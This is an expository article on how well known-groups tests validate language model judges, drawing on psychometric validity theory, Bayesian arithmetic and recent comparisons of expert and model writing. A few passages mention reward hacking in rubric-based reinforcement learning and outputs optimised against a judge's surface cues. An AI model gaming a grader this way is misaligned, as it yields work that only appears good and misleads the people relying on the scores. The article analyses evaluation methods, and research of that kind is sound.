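# What Known-Groups Validation Establishes About Language Model Judges

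## Language model judges and the known-groups test

A language model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade text. It either scores a single piece of writing or chooses between two. Researchers and companies use judges because open-ended writing, such as a summary of a study or a reply to a patient, has no answer key, and because human graders are slow and expensive. Anyone who relies on a judge needs some reason to think its scores track the quality in question. One popular way to get such a reason is the known-groups test. The judge scores work from people who should be good at the task, usually experts, and work from a source that should be worse, usually a model. The test checks whether the judge scores the experts' work higher.

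The known-groups test is easy to run and understand. It is harder to determine how much a pass supports, which depends heavily on how the scores will be used.

### What a judge takes in and gives out

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and described three formats still in use. In single-answer grading, the judge gets a question and one answer and returns a number. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and instructs it to reason step by step before giving a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

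In pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This can reveal differences that single scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, then had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. This was a hard test because the answers were very similar, but the result led the team to run every later comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same answer won both times.

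Reference-guided grading adds a trusted answer to the prompt. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times out of 20 with the plain prompt. This fell to 3 times out of 20 with a reference answer, even though GPT-4 had written the reference itself, before seeing the answers it was to grade.

A newer format uses a rubric, a list of separate criteria on which the judge returns a yes or a no. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the format formally. Each prompt has its own weighted criteria, some with negative weights, and the weighted verdicts combine into one number. A rubric for research summaries might give 5 points for stating the main result correctly, 3 for reporting the sample size, and −4 for claiming a cause where the study found only a correlation. A summary that states the result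 correctly, omits the sample size and makes the unsupported causal claim would score 5 − 4 = 1. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) report in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 5,000 cases and 48,562 distinct criteria.

### What people use judges for

Language model judges were first used for benchmarking, which means comparing systems on a fixed set of questions. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 human graders, mostly graduate students. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader on 85% of comparisons, while two human graders agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, which still supported the conclusion that a strong model could stand in for a human grader.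 Researchers quickly adopted the idea. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. They found that 46% of the 2025 papers used judges and 43% used human evaluation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of papers used judges.

Judges also choose among responses, which engineers call best-of-N selection. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a model writes N complete responses to a question, the judge gives each an integer score from 0 to 100, and the system keeps the response with the highest score.

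Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. For much of mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer. Where no such check exists, a judge can mark each response against a rubric, and the total becomes the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training then depends strongly on the quality of the judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, lists creative writing and long-form generation among the tasks for which developers now train models with related methods.

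Benchmark scores are usually reported in a table for people to read. When scores are used for selection or training, they directly determine which texts are kept, so a judge's mistaken preference for some kind of phrasing takes effect without anyone having to check or approve it.

### The test and its statistics

The known-groups test comes from fields that measure things nobody can observe directly, such as quality of life, which measurement specialists call constructs. A researcher cannot check a questionnaire against the construct, but may have outside grounds for thinking that one group of people has more of it than another. *Psychometric properties and comparison of four health utility approaches among myopia patients* predicted that people with milder myopia would score higher on health questionnaires than people with worse eyesight, and compared the two groups. When the test is applied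 to a language model judge, the judge replaces the questionnaire and the texts it scores replace the patients. The construct might be the soundness of an argument or the accuracy of a summary.

The simplest statistic is the mean difference, the experts' average score minus the models' average. Its size depends on the scale, so researchers usually standardise it:

d = (expert mean − model mean) / pooled standard deviation

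The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of scores within each group. A d of 1 means the two group averages are one pooled standard deviation apart. The third statistic, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly drawn expert text outscores a randomly drawn model text, with ties counting as half. If a judge's scores do not distinguish the groups, its AUC is 0.5.

Researchers normally add a significance test, but a large enough sample will make even a trivial difference significant. For that reason, *Comparison of the psychometric performance of experimental EuroQol Toddler and Infant Populations*, a study of health questionnaires for young children, counted a result as good only if it was significant and d reached 0.8. These cut-offs are conventions, and *Assessing the reliability and responsiveness of the SF-6Dv2 and comparing its validity*, a study of colorectal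 cancer patients, called a d of 0.5 or more large.

An invented example shows how the numbers fit together. Suppose a judge scores summaries of research papers from 1 to 10. Summaries by human experts average 7.5, summaries by an older model average 5.5, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. The mean difference is 2 points, so d = 2/1 = 2. To get the AUC, assume that scores in both groups follow a bell curve, and draw one summary from each. The difference between the two scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The chance that it comes out above zero is

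AUC = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. The expert's summary wins about 92 draws in 100. By the standards of health measurement this is an enormous effect, since a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.71. Even so, the older model's summary comes out ahead in 8 draws out of 100, and a cut-off halfway between the averages, at 6.5, would put about 16% of each group on the wrong side.

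### Three claims that a pass might support

The people who built this invented judge could now make at least three claims about it.

The most modest claim is that the judge separates these two groups of summaries, tending to score the experts' higher than the older model's. The d of 2 and the AUC of 0.92 measure this separation, and the claim is safe if there are a decent number of summaries.

Judges are usually used to rank systems of similar quality, rather than to tell experts from an outdated model. Two new models might differ by a tenth of a point on the invented scale, whereas the groups in the test differed by two full points. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and human graders rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Choosing among drafts poses the same difficulty, because the drafts come from one model and answer one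 prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examines a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts. When that judge chose the best of four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave tied scores to 67% of pairs.

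The most demanding claim is that scores remain valid when outputs are optimised against the judge by selection, training or rewriting. In the invented example, neither the experts' summaries nor the older model's were written to score well with the judge, so the test includes none of the kind that training against the judge would produce in large numbers.

### How researchers check judges in practice

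Most validation studies compare a judge's scores with some reference. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) describe the usual workflow, in which researchers choose the criteria, tune the prompt, score everything, and then report a correlation with a reference metric they chose themselves. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of scores, and they object that this workflow covers only one aspect of it. They also argue that validity belongs to an interpretation in its context, so showing that a judge's scores are valid for one task does not make them valid for the next, although many papers proceed as if it did.

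The fullest count of validation practices comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label posts, headlines and survey answers. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers with 50 such measurement tasks. In 22 papers, covering 39 tasks, the researchers compared the model's output with reference labels, a check known as convergent validity. They reported no validation for 8 tasks and only one kind for 28 of the other 42. Some comparisons also used few reference labels, including one that covered 50 of 68,000 posts. Desai and colleagues list six kinds of evidence that researchers could collect, but do not name the known-groups test. The closest kind on their list is probably hypothesis validity, which concerns whether measurements match what theory predicts.

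Computer scientists check less often. Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' survey that used a language model judge, 254 compared it with human judgments. In those comparisons, the judges' scores correlated moderately with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. Some comparisons are also very small. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 judge of research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, but the study used only ten pairs of reports.

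Few papers on judges seem to use the term "known-groups". One that does is *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), in which models rated how well-founded a recommendation could be. Experts supplied 40 prompts in sets of four, with one prompt in each set for every tier from no warrant to strong warrant. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings were on average one tier away from the experts' labels, compared with 1.42 tiers when the labels were shuffled within each set, a significant difference. The model chose the exact tier for 37.5% of prompts, compared with an expected 25% for shuffled labels. So a model can do clearly better than chance on a known-groups test and still put most items in the wrong tier.

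*Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) applies the known-groups test to an instrument that scores the complexity of model-written scenarios. The 4,238 scenarios were generated from prompts asking for simple, moderate or complex ones, which scored 16.5, 30.0 and 43.5 on average. Adjacent tiers differ by about 13.5 points, but scores vary more towards the complex end, so d, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 2.1 between simple and moderate and 1.2 between moderate and complex. According to the paper, recovering the intended tier does not show agreement with human outcomes such as error rates or expert ratings of difficulty.

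Neither study compares experts with models. In studies that do, judges have not always scored the humans higher. Judges in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) rated model-written research questions as highly novel. Two experts compared 50 of these questions with the human originals for non-obviousness and preferred the originals in 78% and 56% of cases. Agreement between experts and judges fell as low as 22%. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, judges from three model families all scored a model's replies to patients above replies drafted by clinicians. This result counts against the judges only if the clinicians' replies were better.

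Researchers more often use the known-groups design without naming it. *ANVIL* (2026), which describes a tool that writes teaching analogies, checked a GPT-5.2 judge partly with deliberately bad examples. On a four-point scale, the judge's agreement with experts was moderate, at 0.66 for coverage of the concept and 0.67 for the strength of the analogy, where 1 is perfect. After the developers merged the four points into two categories, roughly adequate and inadequate, agreement rose to 1.00 and 0.81.

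Some benchmarks for judges have the same structure. They pair an answer from a strong model with an answer from a weak one and count the judge as right when it picks the strong model's answer, as in part of RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models. The label comes from who produced the answer, as the label "expert" does in the invented example. The accuracy that such a benchmark reports is closely related to the AUC. It is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer from the supposedly better producer, where both answers respond to the same prompt.

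## Why a difference between groups is weak evidence

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what a difference between groups can show in a known-groups test of a questionnaire.

### Group differences in validity theory

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how a researcher could defend the claim that a test measures a quality when no fully adequate measure of that quality exists. The first method they list is comparing groups. Others include correlating the test with other tests and studying how people arrive at their answers. Their example of a group comparison is Thurstone and Chave's scale of attitudes towards the church, on which church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. Attendance is only a rough sign of the attitude the scale was meant to measure, since some people go out of habit and some believers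 stay at home. Still, finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale.

Because group membership is only a rough sign of what a test is meant to measure, Cronbach and Meehl expected the groups to overlap. They thought too close a match was a warning, and that an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect. Similarly, an AUC of 1.00 for the invented judge of research summaries would be more worrying than its AUC of 0.92, because some experts write poor summaries and an older model sometimes writes a good one. A judge that never mixes up the groups may be detecting who wrote the summaries rather than how good they are.

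They also showed why one confirmed prediction is weak evidence. Suppose students' scores on a test rise with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The researcher then finds that four groups score in the order a theory of anxiety predicts: patients with anxiety states score highest, followed by patients with depression, people without a diagnosis, and people with psychopathic personalities. Scores are also almost unrelated to social class, career aims and values, which makes it fairly safe to reject ambition as the explanation. On this view, a passed known-groups test is one successful prediction, and its strength as evidence depends on which other explanations the researcher has ruled out.

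Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick took validity to cover both how people interpret scores and how they act on them. He named two general ways scores can go wrong. A test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can vary with something outside the construct, as when clues in a question's format let some people do well without the relevant knowledge. A judge that rewards confident phrasing would have the second fault, which could help it pass known-groups validation.

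Messick thought that expected differences between groups were probably more illuminating than correlations between tests. But his example compares the strategies that novices and experts use to solve problems, which reveals much more than comparing their total scores. He also insisted on evidence against plausible rival explanations. He would presumably count a pass on a known-groups test in a judge's favour, but would not accept it alone as grounds for using the judge's scores.

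The practical difficulty is deciding which evidence to collect. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) proposed that researchers first write out every step between a score and the conclusion they want to draw from it, then look for evidence on the most doubtful steps. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* calls this chain of steps the interpretation/use argument. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) sets out its four usual steps. For a language model judge, the first goes from one text to a score, the second from a sample of scored texts to a system's general level, the third from that level to the quality that matters outside the test, and the fourth from that quality to a decision, such as releasing one model instead of another.

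Cook and Hatala place comparisons of experts and novices under the third link, extrapolation, so the other three links need other evidence. In *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, Radkowitsch, Fischer and colleagues (2020) tested a computer simulation for medical students on students with little prior knowledge, advanced students and practising doctors. The groups differed in the accuracy and efficiency of their diagnoses and in how well they shared information with a colleague. The information-sharing measure therefore passed the known-groups test, but it did not show satisfactory consistency from one patient case to the next, which is a weakness in the second link.

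Radkowitsch and colleagues nevertheless regarded the group differences as their most important evidence. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they planned to use the simulation in experiments that compare the average performance of groups, much as the test itself does. Few developers want a judge only to tell experts' summaries from an outdated model's, but one who did could make the same argument.

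Whether the evidence for a test is good enough depends on how the scores will be used. Cook and Hatala give the example of a checklist for lumbar puncture, a procedure in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back. The evidence for the checklist included agreement between raters and a finding that more experienced residents scored higher. Cook and Hatala judged this evidence good enough for deciding whether a first-year resident could try the procedure on a real patient under supervision, but not for certifying neurologists to perform it alone.

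Some theorists take the stricter view that validity has little to do with how scores are used. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues develop a similar causal account in *Rethinking psychological measurement* and contrast it with current guidelines, which tie validity to whether interpretations of scores are acceptable. A known-groups result is a correlation between scores and group membership. By the causal standard, it supports a judge only to the extent that the experts' scores were higher because their summaries were more accurate, rather than because of something that accompanies accuracy. Changing only a summary's accuracy and checking whether the score changes would provide more direct evidence.

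These theorists disagree about what validity is, but they reach much the same conclusion about the known-groups test. Each of them needs some reason to prefer the construct to rival explanations of the difference between groups.

### Grey hair and sterile technique

Cook (2015), in *Much ado about differences*, argued that known-groups tests almost never supply that reason. Cook was writing about medical education, where researchers often validate an instrument by showing that staff physicians score higher than trainees. Staff physicians would also score higher on an instrument that counted grey hairs, because they are usually older. Cook presents a set of scores that could equally well come from a test of cardiology, a test of lung medicine or a "grey hair index".

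The groups in a known-groups test differ in many ways at once, so a difference in their scores has several possible explanations. Statisticians call this problem confounding. For example, a count of grey hairs could separate experienced doctors from students without measuring clinical skill. The problem is harder to spot with a new instrument, because researchers see only the pattern of scores and not what produced it. Experts' summaries of research papers may well be more accurate than an older model's, but they may also differ in length and phrasing, and the experts may have read the whole paper when the model had only the abstract. A judge that responded to any one of these differences could pass a known-groups test.

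Cook and Hatala give a more plausible example of measuring the wrong construct. Suppose an assessment meant to measure suturing, the stitching of wounds, instead measures sterile technique and ignores suturing. An investigator tries it on third-year medical students and senior physicians. The physicians score significantly higher because they are better at keeping a wound sterile, and the investigator concludes that the assessment measures suturing. This conclusion is wrong even though the physicians really are better at suturing, as the investigator assumed.

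This example is the more troubling one for anyone validating a judge, because sterile technique is a real medical skill that goes with suturing. A judge meant to measure scientific soundness could similarly be measuring familiarity with a field's vocabulary, which specialists would have more of than an old model. The judge would work tolerably well as long as vocabulary and soundness went together, but would start to fail on systems that had mastered only the vocabulary.

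Failing to find an expected difference is more informative. If physicians scored no higher than students on a test of suturing, that would be strong evidence against the test, since almost any sensible measure of suturing should separate them. Cook cites earlier studies in which checklists meant to measure clinical reasoning failed to separate more expert doctors from less expert ones. This may be partly because, as Cook and Hatala note, checklists often reward thoroughness at the expense of actions that may better reflect competence. Cook concludes that separating known groups may be necessary for valid scores but can never be sufficient.

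Cook also objects that the groups rarely resemble the people the instrument will be used to assess, and that extreme groups make a test look more accurate than it is. A further objection is that the procedure reverses how scores are used in practice. Teachers use scores to tell apart trainees at a similar stage whose abilities are unknown, whereas the known-groups test starts with people whose abilities are supposedly known and confirms that their average scores differ. A difference in averages does not guarantee that the scores will sort individuals correctly.

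Some researchers also use the pooled groups to estimate reliability, which Cook calls a serious conceptual flaw. To see why, suppose that half the variance in the invented judge's scores within each group is noise, so that reliability within either group is 0.5. The average scores for the experts and the older model are two points apart, so pooling equal numbers of their summaries adds a between-group variance of 1 to the within-group variance of 1. The noise variance is still 0.5, but the total is now 2, so reliability rises to 0.75 even though the judge is no better at telling one expert's summary from another's.

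The comparison is popular despite these problems. Cook and Hatala reviewed 417 studies of simulation-based assessment in medicine and found that 306 of them, or 73%, compared experts with novices. Of those, 138 reported no other validity evidence. Only 128 of the 417 related the scores to a separate measure. Kane had warned in 1990 that researchers without guidance on which evidence mattered would choose one easy kind and treat it as a complete answer. Cook and Hatala suspect that researchers compare experts with novices at least partly because it is easy.

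### What a pass and a failure are worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the asymmetry precise. For two competing explanations of a judge's scores it takes this form:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a valid judge passes / chance that a surface-cue judge passes)

A surface-cue judge responds to features such as length or phrasing instead of the construct. Suppose, for illustration, that a valid judge would pass the known-groups test 95% of the time and a surface-cue judge 85% of the time, and that before the test the judge seems equally likely to be either kind.

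Suppose there are 200 judges, 100 valid and 100 that rely on surface cues. If 95 of the valid judges and 85 of the surface-cue judges pass, a judge that passes has a 95/180, or about 53%, chance of being valid, up from 50% before the test. Of the 20 judges that fail, 5 are valid, so a judge that fails has a 25% chance of being valid. A failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass, but only 10% of the judges fail.

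Repeating the test with new experts adds only limited evidence. Five passes in a row would raise the probability to about 64% if the passes were independent. They probably would not be, because if a judge passed by rewarding some habit of expert prose, the next group of experts will tend to share that habit.

A pass has limited value because the surface-cue judge also passes 85% of the time. The table keeps the valid judge's pass rate at 95% and the starting odds at even, and varies only the surface-cue judge's pass rate.

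| Chance that a surface-cue judge passes | Probability of validity after a pass | Probability of validity after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 53% | 25% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

In the top row, both kinds of judge pass equally often, so a pass provides no evidence. In the bottom row, a single pass is strong evidence. Yet the judge could have a d of 2 and an AUC of 0.92 in both rows, because neither statistic shows what else could have separated the groups. A larger sample would reduce uncertainty about the difference but not about its cause.

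A researcher can sometimes make a pass stronger evidence of validity by choosing the groups differently. To test whether the judge simply rewards polished prose, the researcher could compare accurate but rough notes from experts with fluent, error-prone summaries from the older model. A judge that rewards polish would tend to prefer the summaries, so its chance of passing might fall to 10%, and a pass would raise the probability of validity from 50% to 90%. That figure accounts only for the polish explanation. If the experts' notes are also shorter, a judge that favours short texts could still pass because of their length.

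How much a failure counts against a judge depends on the other number, the 95% chance that a valid judge passes. Cronbach and Meehl listed three readings of a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was a poor test of it. For a language model judge, the theory includes the belief that the experts' work is better, which is not always a safe assumption. If doubt about that belief lowered a valid judge's chance of passing from 95% to 85%, valid and invalid judges would pass equally often, and a failure would not help the researcher tell which kind they had. So Cook's claim that a missing difference is serious applies where the ranking of the groups is beyond reasonable dispute, as it is for medical students and senior physicians stitching wounds.

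### What the test is good for

Cook does not want researchers to abandon the test, and lists its advantages as simplicity, convenience, low cost, high statistical power and short duration. A team that already has two sets of texts can run it in an afternoon. How useful the result is depends on what the team was worried about.

The calculation so far leaves out a third kind of judge, one that is broken. Its prompt might cut off the second half of every summary, or a programming mistake might attach scores to the wrong texts. If its scores are unrelated to the groups, it would pass a one-sided test at the usual significance level about 5% of the time. If all three kinds are equally likely before the test, at 33% each, a pass lowers the chance that the judge is broken to about 3%. The chance that it is valid rises to 51%, and the chance that it responds to surface cues rises to 46%. The test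 takes little effort and nearly rules out a broken judge, but it barely helps distinguish a valid judge from one that responds to surface cues.

For this reason, it makes sense to run the test early, before more expensive validation, as a basic check that the setup works. Cook and Hatala's figures suggest that many researchers do no further validation.

Predicting the order of several groups, as with Cronbach and Meehl's diagnosed groups, can make a pass harder to achieve. A judge that scores at random will put the averages of two groups in the predicted order half the time. With four groups there are 24 possible orders, so it will produce the predicted one only about 4% of the time. But adding groups does little to rule out a rival explanation that predicts the same order. First-year students, final-year students, junior doctors and senior physicians would come out in the predicted order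 on a test of surgical skill, but they would probably come out in that order on the grey hair index too, because each group tends to be older than the last.

Comparisons help more when they are unlike one another. Cronbach and Meehl describe research on one scale of a long personality questionnaire. The scale's developers had based it on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. High school students whom their classmates considered least responsible scored higher than those considered most responsible, and professional actors also had raised scores. Clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted all of this. It is hard to think of an irrelevant characteristic that careless hunters, irresponsible teenagers and actors all share, so these results together are stronger evidence than three more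 comparisons of patients with healthy people would have been.

Cook adds that known-groups tests are most interesting when they produce a surprise, such as a difference between groups that should score the same. Someone validating the judge of research summaries could use both ideas in three comparisons. The first could compare summaries by people who had read the whole paper with summaries by people who had read only the abstract. The second could compare the same writers' summaries before and after they corrected factual errors. The third could compare equally accurate summaries from two journals with different house styles, where a valid judge should find no difference. A judge that favors long summaries might pass the first comparison, but that preference would help it little in the second if the corrections left the length unchanged, and would count against it in the third if one journal's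 summaries were longer.

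## Whether experts are still the better group

A known-groups test of a judge usually assumes that the experts' work is better than the models'. That assumption needs checking, because models improved so quickly between 2024 and 2026 that a ranking from one year could be wrong the next. The most direct check is a blinded comparison, in which qualified people assess work from both groups without knowing who produced it.

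### Professional work

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind across 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accountancy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, each with a finished product, such as a document or spreadsheet. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's product with unlabelled ones from models. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model had nine per task.

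The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons, so graders preferred the expert's work in only 52.4%. A judge that agreed perfectly with the graders' consensus would have had a mediocre score on a known-groups test with these texts, and a team that expected an AUC of 0.92 might have rejected it.

The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised a model could have favoured or penalised it. The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is an unreliable label for a pair of texts.

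Models soon overtook the experts on this measure. A later summary of *GDPval* reports that the top model won or tied about 74% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these figures include ties, they do not show how often the model's work was strictly better, but the expert's work beat GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of comparisons.

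More recent results are harder to use. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed scores from GDPval-AA v2, a variant run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, instead of wins or ties against experts. In October, OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1. *GDPval-AA v2*, from systems-analysis.ru, puts human experts' work at roughly 1,000. OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,760, but Gemini 3.1 Pro at 962, slightly below the experts. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had won or tied 67.3% of comparisons on the original measure. Ties or a different setup could explain the discrepancy. Either way, assuming which group is better would be risky when testing a judge on that model's work.

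The first version of GDPval-AA used a single language model as its judge, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of judges for the current one. Using one judge's verdict that models beat experts as the known fact for validating another judge is circular without evidence that the first judge agrees with experts. That evidence is fairly thin. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compared a Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge with experts on 32 pairs and found agreement on 23, or 72%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%.

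### Research writing

Experts were still clearly the better group in a task closer to the invented example of research summaries. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The annotators compared two anonymous drafts of a literature review, shown in random order, on five qualities: coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research, and overall usefulness as a starting point.

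Human drafts won 696 of the 904 decisive matches against AI systems on overall usefulness, or 77%. Their Elo rating was 1,669, compared with 1,449 for GPT-5.2, the best of the nine AI systems in the main comparison. Human drafts also ranked first in a small biology pilot. However, some annotators may have recognised a human draft, because the topics came from widely cited surveys and annotators could look up papers as they worked.

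The human drafts' lead depended heavily on which system they were compared with. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was almost 1,270 points. In a separate comparison on a subset of the topics, Open Deep Research, a system designed for this kind of work, came within 80 points of the human drafts, a gap at which the humans would win about 61% of matches. On structure, the gap was only 12 points, or about 52%. Assuming that the experts' review was the better one was therefore safe against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only a little better than chance against Open Deep Research.

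It also depends on the quality in question. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, took passages from papers published in 2022, before researchers had ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5-turbo improve them with prompts that scientists commonly use. Twenty researchers in language processing then compared 200 pairs of original and improved passages, with two people rating each pair. On a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers favour the model's version, the averages were:

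| Quality | Average preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | −0.44 | below 0.001 |
| Excitement | −0.25 | below 0.001 |
| Authenticity | −0.12 | 0.019 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.08 | 0.054 |

The average for trustworthiness was near zero because raters disagreed, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others strongly preferring the model's versions. Validating a judge of clarity by checking that it scored the researchers' originals higher would mean using the wrong ranking, and for trustworthiness there would be no agreed ranking to use.

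These effects are modest and come from a pilot study. Miletić and Falk chose the pairs by hand after removing noisy passages and obvious model artefacts, which may have helped the model. The raters judged how the passages read, not whether they were true. Still, even GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by 2026, reversed the expected order on clarity. It was editing an expert's work and could keep the substance while smoothing the prose, which helps explain the result.

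### Judges that reverse the experts' order

Zhao and colleagues also gave 500 of their comparisons to a language model judge, Qwen3-235B. The judge gave human drafts an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap gives a human draft practically no chance of beating a GPT-5.2 draft. The judge ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten on overall usefulness, though the experts had ranked them first, and it rated them far below GPT-5.2 on all five qualities.

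If the human drafts are left out, the judge ranks the nine AI systems almost exactly as the experts do, with a rank correlation of about 0.97 on the published ratings. The problem therefore mostly concerns the human drafts.

This result comes from a single judge, run once per comparison. Zhao and colleagues tried three other judges, whose rankings of all ten groups correlated with the experts' at 0.64 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.47 for Qwen3-235B. The stronger judges' rankings were closer to the experts', but a correlation of 0.81 does not show that a judge ranked the human drafts first. A judge that ranked the AI systems in the same order as the experts but put the human drafts sixth instead of first would still have a correlation of 0.82.

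*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), a study of search engines, found a similar reversal and tested one possible cause. The researchers had language model judges grade the relevance of passages to search queries, then used the grades to score different ways of ranking the passages. They built one ranking from human relevance labels, so it was ideal by human standards. On the 2019 queries, it scored 0.892 out of 1 with human labels, and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the scores were 0.864 and 0.947, and all seven model-based rankings scored above the ideal one.

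A preference for model-written text cannot explain this, because every ranking drew on the same human-written passages. Balog and colleagues still tested for such a preference by having Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. The rewritten passages did not get higher grades overall, and slightly more of them received low grades. So a judge can favour systems that select passages much as it would without favouring model-written prose. The ideal ranking also had an advantage under human labels, because it was constructed from them.

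Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, found the opposite about model-written text. They had several models choose between consumer products, academic papers or films using descriptions written by a person or by a model. The models consistently tended to choose the options that a model had described. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between the results. A product description is meant to make the product appealing, whereas rewriting a passage does not change whether it answers a search query. Laurito and colleagues also asked for a choice between two texts, which can reveal a slight preference that would not show up in a four-point relevance grade. Neither result supports a general rule about how judges treat model-written text, and a judge's preference for its own model family is a separate problem.

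### Three readings of a failed test

When a judge scores models above experts, there are three possible explanations. The judge may be bad, with scores that do not track any quality of interest. The assumption that experts are the better group may be wrong, in which case the models' work is better and the judge's scores are correct. Or the judge may be measuring the wrong construct, such as clarity when the researcher wanted accuracy. Unlike a bad judge, a judge that scores clarity well could still be useful to someone who wants clear summaries.

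The failed test looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes further evidence about the same texts.

| Check | Bad judge | Wrong assumption about the groups | Wrong construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded experts compare the texts on the intended quality | They prefer the experts' work | They prefer the models' work | They prefer the experts' work |
| Blinded experts rate other qualities too | The judge matches them on none | The judge matches them on the intended quality | The judge matches them on a different quality |
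| Someone adds factual errors, where accuracy is intended | The score hardly moves | The score falls | The score hardly moves, but falls if the prose becomes less clear |

The blinded comparison should come first, since it can show that the judge is not at fault. The graders have to compare the texts on the intended quality, because they may themselves be responding to clarity if they say only which text they prefer. If they split evenly, the groups have no known order and the test should not have been run on those texts.

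In *LitReview Arena*, experts found the human drafts more useful overall, and pairs of experts agreed with each other 86% of the time. This is fairly convincing evidence that the judge's result doesn't come from a wrong assumption about which drafts were more useful. The evidence is weaker for research suggestions and support for claims, where pairs agreed only 56% of the time. A badly worded question is also unlikely to explain the result, because the judge's prompt used the same five questions as the experts' instructions.

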